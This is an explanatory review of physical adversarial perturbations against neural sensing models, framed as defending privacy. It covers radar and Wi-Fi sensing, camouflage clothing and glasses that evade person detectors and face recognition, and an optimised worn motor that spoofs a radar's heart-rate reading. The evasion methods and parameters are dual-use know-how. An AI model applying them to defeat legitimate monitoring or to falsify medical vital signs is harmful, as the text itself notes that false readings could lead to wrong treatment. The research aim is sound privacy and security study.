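# Adversarial physical perturbations against neural sensing models, and their use for privacy defence

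## How sensing models read people, and what an adversarial input does to them

A sensing model is a neural network that infers facts about people or objects from sensor measurements. It might infer a person's pulse from a radar echo, their identity from the way their walk disturbs a Wi-Fi signal, or their words from a microphone recording. A physical perturbation is a change someone makes to the scene before the sensor records it, so that the network's output is wrong. Most research treats these perturbations as a danger to people who rely on the network. A smaller line of work uses them to benefit the person being observed, who may not have agreed to the sensing or know that a sensor is there.

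*Anti-Sensing* (2025) describes how a small motor worn on the body can change a radar's heart-rate reading without anyone altering the radar, its software or its recordings. The radar is ultra-wideband (UWB), meaning that it spreads its signal over a very broad band of frequencies, and it can detect a pulse through a wall. A neural network converts the echo into a heart rate. In the paper's introductory drawing, the network puts a person's pulse at 85 beats per minute (bpm) without the motor and at 98 bpm when the person wears the motor, which moves back and forth. The drawing is only an illustration, but one of the recorded samples is close to it, with a true pulse of 86 bpm and the motor oscillating at 98 bpm.

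### From a heartbeat to a number

*Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes* (Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues, 2026) describes sensing as a chain that applies equally to radar, Wi-Fi, lidar and cameras. The chain starts with an event, such as a chest wall rising and falling. Radio waves bounce off the chest and carry the event to the sensor as a signal. The sensor's electronics turn the signal into a measurement, a series of numbers. Software extracts features from those numbers, such as the strength of each rhythm between 48 and 120 cycles a minute. An inference function, now often a neural network, maps the features to an answer, such as 85 bpm, "walking" or "nobody home".

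Engineers divide the later part of the chain in different ways. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of radio sensing, adds a cleaning stage between measurement and features, in which software filters out noise and corrects for imperfect hardware. With deep learning, the division between features and inference is less clear because the network learns its own features.

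A heartbeat moves the chest by only a fraction of a millimetre. A common kind of radar sends out chirps, short signals whose frequency climbs steadily, and measures distance from the delay of the echo. It can separate two objects only if their distances from the radar differ by at least c/(2B), where c is the speed of light and B is the range of frequencies in the chirp. Even when B is a generous 4 GHz, this limit is 3.75 centimetres, far too coarse to detect a heartbeat. The radar therefore uses distance only to pick out the patch of space where the person sits, and measures the chest's movement from the phase of the echo, which is the point in its cycle at which the wave arrives.

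If the chest moves by a distance d, the wave's path changes by 2d, because the wave travels out and back. Each full wavelength λ of extra path turns the phase through a full circle, 2π radians. The change in phase is therefore

φ = 4πd/λ

and, as Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) explain in *PrivyWave*, the software recovers the movement by running the formula backwards from one chirp to the next: d = λφ/4π. Take a movement of 0.3 mm. At 77 GHz the wavelength is about 3.9 mm and the phase turns by about 0.97 radians, or 55 degrees, which is easy to see. At 4.3 GHz, the frequency of the radar in *Anti-Sensing*, the wavelength is about 70 mm and the same movement turns the phase by only 0.05 radians, or 3 degrees. The lower frequency gives the network a fainter trace to work with, so noise and stray motion matter more.

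The formula applies equally to a chest, a curtain or a motor. If a motor and a chest are at about the same distance from the radar, the antenna receives the sum of their echoes. At 4.3 GHz, the phase changes are small enough that the recovered movement is roughly a blend of the two, weighted towards the stronger reflector. Filtering does not separate them if the motor's frequency falls within the heartbeat band, which Gao and colleagues give as usually 0.8 to 2.0 Hz, or 48 to 120 bpm. A motor running at 98 bpm (1.63 Hz) passes through the filter, while one vibrating at 10 Hz would mostly be removed.

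Wi-Fi can do something similar without radar hardware. A receiver has to know how walls, furniture and people have distorted a transmission before it can decode the data, so it compares a known part of each packet with what arrived. The result is the channel state information (CSI), which contains a complex number for every pair of antennas at each of the many narrow frequency bands in the channel. Each number records how much the surroundings weakened the signal and how far they shifted its phase. Kortz and colleagues treat the channel as the sum of a static part (the direct path and the reflections off walls) and a part due to the event being sensed. When somebody crosses the room or breathes, the second part changes and the CSI fluctuates with it. Anyone who collects the CSI from successive packets therefore has a record of movement.

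### What contactless sensing can infer, and where companies sell it

Heart rate and breathing are the obvious targets. Gao and colleagues put the range of millimetre-wave radar, at 60 to 77 GHz, at three to five metres, and the radar works through clothing. A smartphone can also detect the movements of heartbeat and breathing from half a metre to a metre and a half away by emitting tones of 18 to 22 kHz and listening for the echo. Cameras can measure pulse too, and *Contactless pulse rate assessment* (2025) considers contactless pulse measurement for use in driving simulators. Neural networks are increasingly used for these measurements. *UWB Radar-based Heart Rate Monitoring* (2025), for example, uses transfer learning, which adapts a network trained on one body of data to another, so that the network does not have to be trained from scratch for each new radar.

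Much of this work has medical aims, such as detecting sleep apnoea, opioid overdose and cardiac arrest. But the same vital signs also carry information about stress, emotion and mental effort, and people can't tell by looking at a sensor in a laptop or speaker what its owner computes from the echo. Rice University's *Scientists camouflage heart rate from invasive radar-based surveillance* describes a hypothetical employer who hides a radar in a work computer and tracks the pulse of staff to judge their breaks, engagement and stress. Dora Zivanovic, one of the researchers, calls this "a technologically possible use case". Han and colleagues also worry about burglary, since a thief outside a house could learn from its Wi-Fi signals that nobody is home.

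Modern Wi-Fi routers use beamforming to aim their transmissions at each device, which must report back how it receives the router's signal. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe the steps in *Beamforming Feedback as a Novel Attack Surface for Wi-Fi Physical-Layer Security*. The router sends a test packet. The device measures its CSI, factorises that matrix, keeps only the part that describes directions, compresses it into a short list of angles and sends the angles back without encryption. Any ordinary Wi-Fi device nearby can record them. The compression discards information, but Zhang and colleagues could still rebuild usable CSI from the angles. With a single-antenna device, their reconstruction defeated CSI-based security checks on the first attempt more than 93 percent of the time. They also list earlier systems that read breathing from this feedback, and one that picked up keystrokes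 on payment terminals.

Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025), in *BFId*, used the same feedback to recognise people. They recorded 197 individuals and identified them with very high accuracy across different walking styles and viewing angles. Tom's Hardware reports a top accuracy of 99.5 percent and notes that the method needs no special equipment, no access to the network and no device on the person. The percentage warrants caution because telling apart 197 recorded volunteers is easier than picking a stranger out of a city. But the ease of collection matters most for privacy, since reading full CSI normally takes modified firmware, whereas anyone can record the feedback over the air.

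The products sold to households are much cruder. In August 2026 the American internet provider Comcast (2026) announced WiFi Motion as part of a package for its customers. The feature detects changes in the radio signal between the router and a stationary device, such as a printer, and sends an alert to the customer's phone. Stan (2026), in *Comcast turns millions of routers into motion detectors*, puts the number of routers in the tens of millions. Customers have to switch the feature on, and Comcast states that it neither records images nor identifies individuals. According to Comcast's support page, the feature can respond to the wave of a hand at its highest setting but cannot always tell a large pet from a child. On the same page, Comcast reserves the right to pass the motion data to third parties in a police investigation, a court case or any dispute involving the company, without further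 notifying the customer. Schneier (2026), in *Wireless Routers as Motion Detectors*, singled out that clause and wrote that the feature "sounds like a great surveillance tool". In Canada, Rogers offers a similar service, also off by default, with seven days of activity history.

A motion alert reveals much less than a heart rate, and at present a purpose-built radar poses a greater risk of covert pulse monitoring than a home router does. Sensing is fairly clearly becoming part of ordinary wireless networks, though. The standards body IEEE (2025) has amended the Wi-Fi standard to support sensing in unlicensed bands between 1 and 7.125 GHz and above 45 GHz. *IEEE 802.11bf*, a paper by Ropitault, Blandino and colleagues from the US standards institute NIST, lists presence detection among the amendment's uses. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2025), where the identification study originated,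 asked for privacy safeguards in the standard, particularly because authoritarian states might use sensing to watch protesters. According to the IEEE 802.11 Working Group's *802.11 Wireless Local Area Networks* page, the sensing amendment came out on 26 September 2025 and a separate one on enhanced privacy on 23 October 2026, so manufacturers had the first for more than a year before the second. Mobile networks are also moving towards sensing. Kortz and colleagues count 32 sensing uses that the cellular standards body 3GPP has studied, and report field tests in China, the European Union and the United States.

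### What an adversarial example is

The network at the end of the chain has a weakness that doesn't come from the physics. It can be fooled by an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has altered, usually only slightly, to make a model give a wrong output. Han and colleagues cite such attacks on gesture recognition, in which undetectable changes to the CSI made the network mistake the gesture.

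If x is the original input, f the model and δ the alteration, the model now computes f(x + δ). The designer of δ keeps its size within a budget ε, commonly by letting no single number in the input change by more than ε. Without a budget the problem would be trivial, because anyone can change the output of a heart-rate model by replacing the whole recording with somebody else's. The designer also chooses whether the perturbation is untargeted, and only has to make the answer wrong, or targeted, and has to produce a particular wrong answer. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with three classes, A, B and C. If the truth is A, an untargeted attack succeeds with either B or C, while an attack targeting C succeeds only with C.

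Finding δ is the training of a neural network turned around. During training, an algorithm holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's internal weights to reduce a loss L, a number that measures how far the output lies from the desired one. The designer of a perturbation holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input. For a target output t, one step is

δ ← clip( δ − α · sign(∇L(f(x + δ), t)), −ε, ε )

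The gradient ∇L shows whether a small increase in each input number would raise or lower the loss. The designer moves every number a small distance α in the direction that lowers it. Clipping then sets any entry outside the range from −ε to ε to the nearest limit, which enforces the budget. For an untargeted perturbation, the designer replaces t with the true answer and changes the minus sign to a plus, so that the loss grows. Of the methods Wu and colleagues list, the fast gradient sign method takes one such step and the basic iterative method takes many.

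Small changes to a model's input can have a large effect if their contributions to the output add up. Suppose that a model computes heart rate as a weighted sum of 1,000 radar samples, and that each weight is either +1 or −1 bpm per unit. If every sample changes by 0.01 units in a random direction, the contributions mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 0.3 bpm. If the sign of each change instead matches the sign of its weight, the contributions all add up and the output rises by 10 bpm, although no sample has changed by more than before. Real networks are not simple sums, but for small input changes they behave enough like them for the gradient to be a good guide to which changes will move the output.

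Most of the theory was developed for classifiers, models that choose from a fixed list of labels. An attack on a classifier either moves the input across the boundary into another class or fails. A heart-rate model performs regression, meaning it outputs a number on a continuous scale, so there is no boundary to cross. An output of 86 for a true pulse of 85 is wrong, but too close to protect anyone's privacy. The designer has to decide how much error is enough, and the natural measure is mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the output and the true value.

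With regression, the attacker must also choose the objective more carefully, because a larger error doesn't always give better protection. An optimiser that only maximises the error may drive the output to 20 bpm or to 220, and a sensor operator who sees 220 for a person sitting at a desk will discard the reading and look for the cause. A targeted loss such as (f(x + δ) − 98)² avoids this because it is smallest when the output is 98 bpm. *Anti-Sensing* uses a targeted loss.

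### Attack on the model, defence of the person

The vocabulary of this field comes from computer security and can mislead. Wu and colleagues write about an attacker who corrupts a brain-computer interface or a heart monitor, exposing its user to confusion, injury or death. In *Anti-Sensing*, the person whose pulse is being measured carries out the "attack" on the radar's neural network. It is clearer to call that person the defender and whoever runs the unwanted sensor the sensor operator.

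Such work is hard to classify. *A Survey of Wireless Sensing Security from a Role-Based View* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts more than 200 publications by whether wireless signals serve as victim, weapon or shield. A body-worn motor that misleads a radar fits at least two of these categories, because the radar is both the victim of a manipulated target and the weapon the wearer needs a countermeasure against. The mathematics doesn't settle which category applies, since the method that gives an intrusive employer a false pulse reading would also give one to a nurse. Kortz and colleagues warn that falsified vital signs could lead to the wrong medical treatment. The two cases differ only in consent and in who controls the device.

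### Where a physical change enters the chain

The gradient step above edits x directly, which assumes that the designer can alter each sample of the recording. A person under observation cannot do this, because the measurement, features and inference all take place inside someone else's equipment, often in another room. They can only change the event itself or the signal on its way to the sensor, by moving, wearing something that moves, putting a reflecting object in the way or sending out a signal of their own. The change must still have its effect on the network after passing through the sensor's electronics and filters, each of which may weaken or distort it. The budget for a motor is therefore a limit on how far and how fast a small device can move, rather than a cap on numbers in a file.

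Distance from the equipment also limits what the designer can know about the target model. In a white-box setting, the designer knows the model completely, including its weights, and can compute the gradient exactly. *Anti-Sensing* works in this setting, so its results are close to a best case for the wearer. In a black-box setting, the designer knows neither the model's structure nor its weights. Wu and colleagues describe the usual workaround, in which the designer feeds the target many inputs, records the outputs, trains a surrogate model on those pairs and computes perturbations on the surrogate. This can work because perturbations that fool one network often fool another that performs the same task, which researchers call transfer.

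But that method assumes that the designer can see the model's outputs. A person watched by a hidden radar supplies inputs but never sees the outputs. They are therefore worse off than the standard black-box attacker, and have to rely on a surrogate model built with a similar sensor and other people's data, or on a perturbation that works regardless of the network.

Kortz and colleagues distinguish physical adversarial examples from what they call physical deepfakes. A physical adversarial example leaves the measurement close to what the real event would produce and exploits a flaw in the inference function, so a better network could in principle still infer the event correctly. A physical deepfake reproduces the measurement that a different event would have caused, so even a perfect network would get it wrong. A motor oscillating at 98 bpm on a person's chest lies somewhere between the two.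 Its designer tuned it against one particular network, but the motor does move 98 times a minute, and a plain frequency counter without a neural network might detect the same rhythm.

Kortz and colleagues define their deepfakes for a scene in which nothing else happens during the manipulation, such as an empty room that is meant to look as if someone is walking through it. A person who wants to hide their pulse cannot meet that condition, because their heart keeps beating behind the motor and the radar records both the true rhythm and the false one.

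## From edited data to real objects: patterns and clothing against cameras

The gradient step in the previous section produces a list of changes to individual numbers. To fool a camera from the outside, a designer has to reproduce those changes in ink, cloth or light, which the camera then converts back into numbers. Most perturbations that seem highly effective in a file stop working after these two conversions.

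The earlier example of 1,000 radar samples shows why. The perturbation worked only because every change matched the sign of its weight. If the weights follow no regular order, shifting the whole pattern by one sample makes about half the signs stop matching, and the effect falls to that of random noise. A printed pattern on clothing shifts like this with every step the wearer takes. At a distance, neighbouring patches of colour blend into one pixel and their opposite changes cancel. Viewing the pattern at an angle squeezes it, lighting changes its colours, the printer cannot produce some of them, and the sensor adds noise.

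*Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) compared the changes needed to fool a face-recognition network with the error introduced by printing and scanning them. Edited photographs defeated the network with an average change of only 1.7 units per pixel of the face. Printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 units per pixel, more than thirteen times as much.

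### What printing destroys

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) perturbed photographs to fool Inception v3, an image classifier. They printed the perturbed images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the cropped photos to the classifier. Each setting used 102 images. The test was easy because the phone pointed almost straight at the page in ordinary indoor light.

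When each pixel could change by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels, the one-step fast gradient sign method reduced the classifier's accuracy to 36 percent on both the files and the photographs. Another method, which takes many small steps towards the class the network considers least likely, cut accuracy to 1 percent on the files but only to 60 percent on the photographs. Kurakin and colleagues use the term "destruction rate" for the share of successful perturbations that stop working once photographed. It was 12.5 percent for the one-step method and 72 percent for the many-step method. When the limit was 4 levels, the many-step method's destruction rate was 90 percent.

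Their explanation is that iterative methods depend on exact combinations of pixel values, which are easily disrupted. Tests with simulated distortions support this. Changes in brightness and contrast undid few perturbations, whereas blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80 or 90 percent of those from the iterative methods. Selecting the images that fooled the network most confidently as digital files didn't help. For the refined method at 16 levels, the destruction rate among those images rose to 87.5 percent.

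*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports that perturbations computed only on digital files again failed after printing. When the researchers instead computed the loss from the classifier's outputs on the printed and photographed versions, accuracy fell to zero in many settings, even though the same perturbations did poorly as digital files. A faint pattern can therefore work in the real world if the optimisation accounts for the printer and the camera.

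### Building the limits into the optimisation

Designers now usually optimise a limited set of parameters θ describing an object that someone can actually build, rather than individual pixels. They use a renderer to compute the image x(θ), then follow the gradient back through the renderer to θ. Sharif and colleagues optimised only the colours of a pair of eyeglass frames, about 6.5 percent of the face image, but allowed large colour changes there. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (Zhou, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes each garment with six colours and 600 movable control points per colour, whose positions determine which colour appears where. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) assembles clothing from 76 small tiles and optimises both the shapes within each tile and the tile's place in the layout.

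Choosing a tile is an all-or-nothing decision, so it has no useful gradient. Wang and colleagues therefore render the image with the chosen tile but compute the gradient as if the spot held a weighted mixture of all the tiles. As the optimisation proceeds, they shift the weights towards one tile until the mixture is nearly a single choice.

Colours need a constraint of their own. Sharif and colleagues printed a palette, photographed it and reduced the results to a set P of 30 colours that their printer could reproduce. They then gave each pixel colour q a non-printability score:

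NPS(q) = ∏ |q − p|, with the product running over all p in P

The score is zero if q equals one of the printable colours, because one factor is then zero, and it rises as q moves farther from all of them. Zhou and colleagues use a stricter rule, converting the six colours into the printer's colour space and back before the optimisation starts, so that the optimiser can use only colours that the printer can make.

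Abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels cause trouble too, since a camera is unlikely to capture them accurately. Sharif and colleagues penalise them through the total variation of the pattern r:

TV(r) = Σ √((r(i,j) − r(i+1,j))² + (r(i,j) − r(i,j+1))²)

For a single row of pixels, total variation is the sum of the jumps between neighbouring values. The row 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 contains the same values but has a total variation of 1. The optimiser minimises the recognition loss plus 0.15 times the total variation and 0.25 times the non-printability score, so it keeps a sharp edge or a hard-to-print colour only where that reduces the recognition loss by more than it adds to the weighted penalties.

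These constraints make the pattern printable. They do not make it work when the wearer turns round. Sharif and colleagues dealt with small movements by optimising one pattern over a whole set of photographs of the wearer, and by shifting the frames up to three pixels and rotating them up to four degrees at each step. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, turned the idea into a general method, expectation over transformation (EOT). Let t be one way in which the world might alter the object on its way to the network, such as a particular angle, distance and lighting, and let T be the probability distribution from which t comes. The designer looks for the altered object x′ that maximises

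E over t ~ T of [ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖ ]

Here y is the wrong answer the designer wants, P is the probability that the network gives it, and x is the unaltered object. LAB is a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people notice, and λ sets how heavily visible changes are penalised. Because t appears in both terms, the penalty applies to the object as the camera records it. Nobody can compute the expectation exactly, so the algorithm draws random transformations at each step and averages their gradients. For three-dimensional objects, Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 poses, at least eight of them new each time.

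A made-up shirt with two adjustable patches, a and b, shows what the averaging changes. The brightness of each patch can lie anywhere between −1 and +1, and a detector's confidence that a person is present is

front view: 0.9 − 0.1a − 0.6b
side view: 0.9 + 0.3a − 0.3b

A designer who considers only the front view sets both patches to +1. This lowers the detector's confidence to 0.2 from the front, but from the side it is 0.9, the same as for a plain shirt (both patches at zero). If the two views are equally likely, the average confidence is 0.9 + 0.1a − 0.45b, and the best choice is a = −1 and b = +1. This second shirt scores 0.4 from the front and 0.3 from the side, for an average of 0.35, compared with 0.55 for the first shirt. If the detector reports a person whenever its confidence exceeds 0.5, the first shirt hides its wearer only from the front, and the second from both directions.

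The result depends on T. If nine views in ten are frontal, the averages become 0.27 and 0.39, and the first shirt does better. Choosing the distribution means guessing where the cameras are. Someone who doesn't know that a camera exists has to allow for a wide range of views, but Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a more visible perturbation.

Their best-known object is a 3D-printed turtle whose surface pattern they optimised so that a classifier would label it a rifle. They simulated lighting, camera noise and the printer's colour errors as well as pose. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82, gave another wrong label in 16 and gave the correct label in 2. For a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso, the corresponding counts were 59, 31 and 10.

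A low average confidence can also hide frames in which the detector is confident. Zhou and colleagues optimise over whole walking sequences and weight each frame by exp(2L), where L is the detector's confidence in that frame, then scale the weights to add up to one. For the first shirt above, with confidences of 0.2 and 0.9, the side view gets 80 percent of the weight. The optimiser then works mainly on the frames in which the wearer is most likely to be detected.

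### Glasses and make-up against face recognition

Sharif and colleagues printed their frames on glossy paper for about 22 cents a pair and stuck them onto real glasses. Three of the researchers wore them to test two recognition networks, one trained on 10 people and the other on 143. The network trained on 143 people misidentified all three in every image. The other misidentified them in 100, 97 and 80 percent of images. The wearer with the 80 percent rate needed bigger frames, because the standard ones failed in every image. He was the only one of the 10 people in the training set who wore glasses, and the researchers suspect that the network had learned to associate glasses with him. Attempts to impersonate a specific person were less reliable, with success rates between 16 and 100 percent.

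The conditions favoured the wearers, who knew the networks' weights, stood at a fixed distance in a room without exterior windows and kept a neutral expression. The networks also had to choose one of the people they were trained to recognise, and Sharif and colleagues counted any wrong name as a success. Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026) explain in *Face De-Identification* that current recognisers instead turn each face into a list of numbers and compare it with the lists for stored faces. To stay anonymous, the wearer has to bring the similarity to their own stored photograph below a threshold that the sensor operator sets, preferably without matching anybody else's.

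*Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021) tested make-up in conditions closer to real surveillance. Participants faced two cameras connected to a recogniser whose internals the designers did not use. The system identified them in 47.6 percent of frames without make-up, 33.7 percent with randomly chosen make-up, and 1.2 percent with make-up planned by an optimiser. Make-up of any kind therefore accounts for about 14 points of the drop, and the design for the other 32 or so. Ordinary accessories, like randomly chosen make-up, have a limited effect. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) found that digitally adding sunglasses to good photographs significantly lowered the accuracy of the recogniser AdaFace, but the scores for true and false matches remained separable.

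Some later designs have fooled commercial products. Wei and colleagues describe a patterned 3D-printed mesh worn directly on the face. In physical tests it got past four commercial services meant to detect fake faces, two mobile systems and two access-control systems. A printed mesh would attract attention in the street, though, and Wei and colleagues note that even for designs meant to be inconspicuous, the claim rests mostly on argument rather than on measurements of what bystanders notice. They also find a lack of standard tests with video from several angles, studies that switch recognisers or change the threshold, and data on how long a worn item keeps working. Until such studies exist, a success rate with one camera and one recogniser is weak evidence that a design will work with others.

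### Clothing against person detectors

A person detector draws boxes around the people in an image and gives each box a confidence score. If the score for a person's box is below a threshold, the system does not report that person, and later steps that rely on the box, such as recognising the person, cannot run. Designers of adversarial clothing therefore usually minimise the score of the box that best overlaps the wearer.

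Thys and colleagues made the first printable patch against person detectors in 2019, according to *PBCAT* (2025), which proposes retraining detectors on perturbed images as a countermeasure. A patch covers little of the body, and a camera loses sight of it when the wearer turns away. Xu and colleagues put a pattern on a T-shirt in 2020, and later designers covered entire outfits, first with repeating textures and then with patterns that resemble ordinary camouflage.

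Wang and colleagues compared these generations on rendered images of a clothed figure. With the detector YOLOv5, the 2019 patch hid the figure in 12.6 percent of images. Random camouflage that nobody had optimised managed 12.8 percent. When they repeated the patch across the whole outfit, its rate rose to 62 percent, so much of its weakness lay in the area it covered. Their own tiled camouflage reached 97.5 percent. Distance reduces the advantage, as these success rates from the renderings show:

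| Pattern | 3 m | 4.5 m | 6 m | 7.5 m | 9 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiled camouflage (Wang and colleagues) | 95.9% | 94.4% | 93.0% | 71.8% | 60.8% |
| Random camouflage | 16.8% | 24.0% | 30.1% | 30.1% | 32.2% |
| 2019 patch | 1.4% | 6.3% | 13.9% | 21.7% | 28.1% |

At nine metres, the detector misses even random camouflage in almost a third of images. Compared with random camouflage, the optimised pattern raises the miss rate by 79 percentage points at three metres, but by only 29 at nine.

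In the same renderings, a pattern that Wang and colleagues optimised for YOLOv8 worked on detectors it was not optimised for, hiding the figure from YOLOv5 in 76 percent of images and from YOLO26, a 2026 model, in 63 percent. The team also made the clothing and filmed people wearing it indoors and outdoors. From most angles, the clothing hid them more than 90 percent of the time, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect.

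Zhou and colleagues give the fullest account of how such clothing performs when worn. They optimised a shirt, trousers and hat against YOLOv3, an older detector, and simulated how the cloth folds as its wearer walks. They then printed the pattern on polyester and recorded 200 video clips. YOLOv3 missed the wearer in 86 percent of frames. Detectors not used in the optimisation missed the wearer less often: YOLOv8 in 84 percent of frames, YOLOX in 81, SSD in 70 and Deformable DETR, which has a quite different architecture, in 63. YOLOv3's miss rate fell to 62 percent without the hat and to 57 percent without the cloth simulation.

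The wearer stayed undetected throughout only 40 percent of clips. For privacy, this figure matters more than the 86 percent of individual frames in which the detector missed the wearer, because one good frame may be enough for an operator to notice someone. If frames were independent, that miss rate would give a wearer only about a 22 percent chance of getting through ten of them undetected. Real frames resemble their neighbours, which improves the wearer's chances, but a person crossing a camera's field of view appears in hundreds of frames. Outfits that Zhou and colleagues optimised frame by frame, without the weighting over sequences, fooled the detector in 71 percent of frames but hid the wearer throughout just 4 percent of clips.

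Adversarial clothing has also been designed for thermal cameras, which ordinary ink would not affect. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026), volunteers in specially made clothing escaped YOLOv9 in 80 percent of cases indoors and 77 percent outdoors, compared with 27 and 23 percent for a random thermal pattern and 7 and 8 percent for ordinary clothes. The effect dropped quickly beyond eight metres. An operator might combine a thermal camera with a visible-light one, hoping that one catches what the other misses. In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026), which used 116 videos of volunteers in groups of two to four, clothing with separate patterns for the two cameras evaded several such combined detectors. In the outdoor visible-light videos of *VFACamou* (2026), printed camouflage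 optimised on one detector, Faster R-CNN, stayed effective on others while pose, angle and distance changed.

Full outfits still defeat recent detectors most of the time within about six to eight metres, but a small patch no longer does. The success rates are not directly comparable because they depend on the detector's confidence threshold. Zhou and colleagues count a frame as a success if confidence falls below 0.3 or the box misses the body almost entirely, whereas part of the thermal study used a threshold of 0.7, so a person detected with 65 percent confidence counted as missed. A sensor operator can lower the threshold and accept more false alarms. None of these outfits was designed to affect cameras that measure the pulse, which need only a patch of bare skin.

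### Cameras that read a pulse from skin colour

Each heartbeat changes the amount of blood under the skin, which changes how much light the skin absorbs. Remote photoplethysmography (rPPG) recovers the pulse from the resulting faint colour changes in a video of the face. *Hiding Your Signals* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual method, in which software finds the face, averages the skin colour in each frame and keeps frequencies between 0.65 and 4 Hz (39 to 240 bpm). The signal is generally strongest in the green channel, because haemoglobin absorbs green light more readily than red or blue.

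Li and colleagues tested video editing as a defence against attacks on login systems that recognise people by the shape of their pulse wave. An attacker who extracted the wave from a video of the victim's face could fool such a system with a success rate of 0.35. When Li and colleagues injected an arbitrary waveform into the face region of the video, the rate fell to 0.05. This helps people who edit their own videos before posting them, but it does nothing against surveillance cameras, which the paper also lists as a source for attackers, because the people filmed never handle the footage.

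Changing the light is the obvious physical equivalent. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Photoplethysmography in Real-World and Extreme Lighting Scenarios*, report that existing models often fail when changes in illumination overwhelm the pulse signal, and that rhythmic changes are especially hard to remove. Driving past evenly spaced street lamps produces such a rhythm, and a lamp could produce one deliberately by brightening and dimming 98 times a minute, a rate the filter lets through.

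But operators can filter out lighting changes that affect the whole scene. One standard method, CHROM, combines the red, green and blue channels into X = 3R − 2G and Y = 1.5R + G − 1.5B, and takes X − αY as the pulse, where α is the ratio of X's fluctuations to Y's. If a white lamp brightens all three channels by 2 percent of their average, X and Y both rise by 2. When the lamp dominates the fluctuations, α is close to 1 and the lamp's contribution nearly vanishes. The pulse remains because it affects the three colours unequally. Shao and colleagues add a second check, a neural network that compares the face with the background and gives less weight to parts of the facial signal that vary in the same way as the background. It performed well on recordings from moving cars, where the light changes constantly.

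Shao and colleagues treated light as a nuisance to remove, and nobody in their recordings was trying to hide a pulse. Their results still suggest that a flickering room lamp would be a poor defence, because it lights the background as well as the face. Coloured light that falls only on the skin would leave no trace in the background, and the projectors that Wei and colleagues describe for face recognition can already aim patterns at a face. Neither pulse study tested make-up or whether such a projector could imitate a pulse convincingly. Static make-up cannot supply a false rhythm, so it could at most weaken the true one by covering the skin, and any bare patch would still carry the signal.

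## Optimising a worn oscillator against heart-rate radar

A motor can produce a false rhythm, which make-up cannot. In May 2025, Md Farhan Tasnim Oshim and four colleagues posted *Anti-Sensing*, which describes such a motor. Oshim lists the work as a paper at that year's ICRA, a robotics conference. The team can adjust only how often the motor moves back and forth and how far, whereas a printed outfit can have thousands of adjustable points.

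### A moving point in a radar image

The radar sends out a short pulse and records the strength of the echo at each delay. A longer delay means a greater distance, so each pulse yields a row of numbers, one for each thin slice of space, or range bin, in front of the radar. In *Anti-Sensing*, each range bin is about 9 mm deep. Stacking the rows from successive pulses gives an image with distance along one side and time along the other. A wall appears as a straight stripe and a breathing chest as a wavy one.

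The simulation treats the motor as a single reflecting point. If r is the motor's rate in cycles per second, A its spatial amplitude and d₀ its average distance from the radar, then at time t the point is at distance

d(t) = d₀ + A · sin(2πrt)

The echo arrives after a delay of 2d(t)/c. Writing p for the shape of the pulse, τ for the delay and a for the strength of the reflection, the point adds this image to the recording:

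S(t, τ) = a · p(τ − 2d(t)/c)

Each row of the image holds one copy of the pulse, and the copy's position along the row shifts back and forth from one row to the next as the point moves.

Choi and Yoon (2023), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for the Real-Time Monitoring of Vital Signs*, describe a real chest in almost the same terms, with one sine wave for breathing and another for the heartbeat. According to *UWB Radar-based Heart Rate Monitoring*, the heartbeat moves the chest wall only about a twentieth as far as breathing does. Because radio echoes add up at the antenna, a designer can add S to a recording of a person made without the motor. This sum doesn't account for the fact that a real reflector may block part of the chest from the radar's view.

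What makes this image useful for optimisation is that it changes smoothly with both parameters. A slight increase in A or r moves the point by an amount that follows from the formula for d:

∂d/∂A = sin(2πrt)  and  ∂d/∂r = 2πtA · cos(2πrt)

The factor t in the second expression means that the phase shift from a small change in rate grows over time. After 30 seconds, a motor running 1 bpm faster is half a cycle ahead of where it would have been. The model's output can therefore be very sensitive to the rate.

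### The algorithm

The designer starts with a recording x, a heart-rate model f, a false target rate y, and initial values for r and A. The algorithm then repeats five steps.

1. It generates the motion, computing the image S(r, A) that the motor would produce at its current rate and amplitude.
2. It adds this image to the recording, which gives x + S(r, A).
3. It runs the model on the sum and computes a loss L that grows with the distance between the model's answer and the false target, for example (f(x + S(r, A)) − y)².
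4. It updates both parameters by a small step that lowers the loss: r ← r − α · ∂L/∂r and A ← A − α · ∂L/∂A.
5. It clips both parameters to their permitted ranges.

Suppose the target is 98 bpm and the model outputs 88, so the loss is 100. If running the motor 1 bpm faster would raise the output by 0.5 bpm, the derivative of the loss with respect to the motor's rate is 2 × (−10) × 0.5 = −10. With a step size α of 0.1, the algorithm raises the motor's rate by 1 bpm and repeats the process.

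The rate is limited to 50 to 100 bpm, a sensible range for an adult at rest, and the amplitude to 25 range bins. The amplitude limit is very loose. At 9 mm per bin it allows 22.5 cm, and a reflector moving with that amplitude at 98 cycles a minute would reach a speed of more than two metres per second. The optimiser may settle on a much smaller amplitude, but the limit does not ensure that the motion is small enough to hide under a sleeve.

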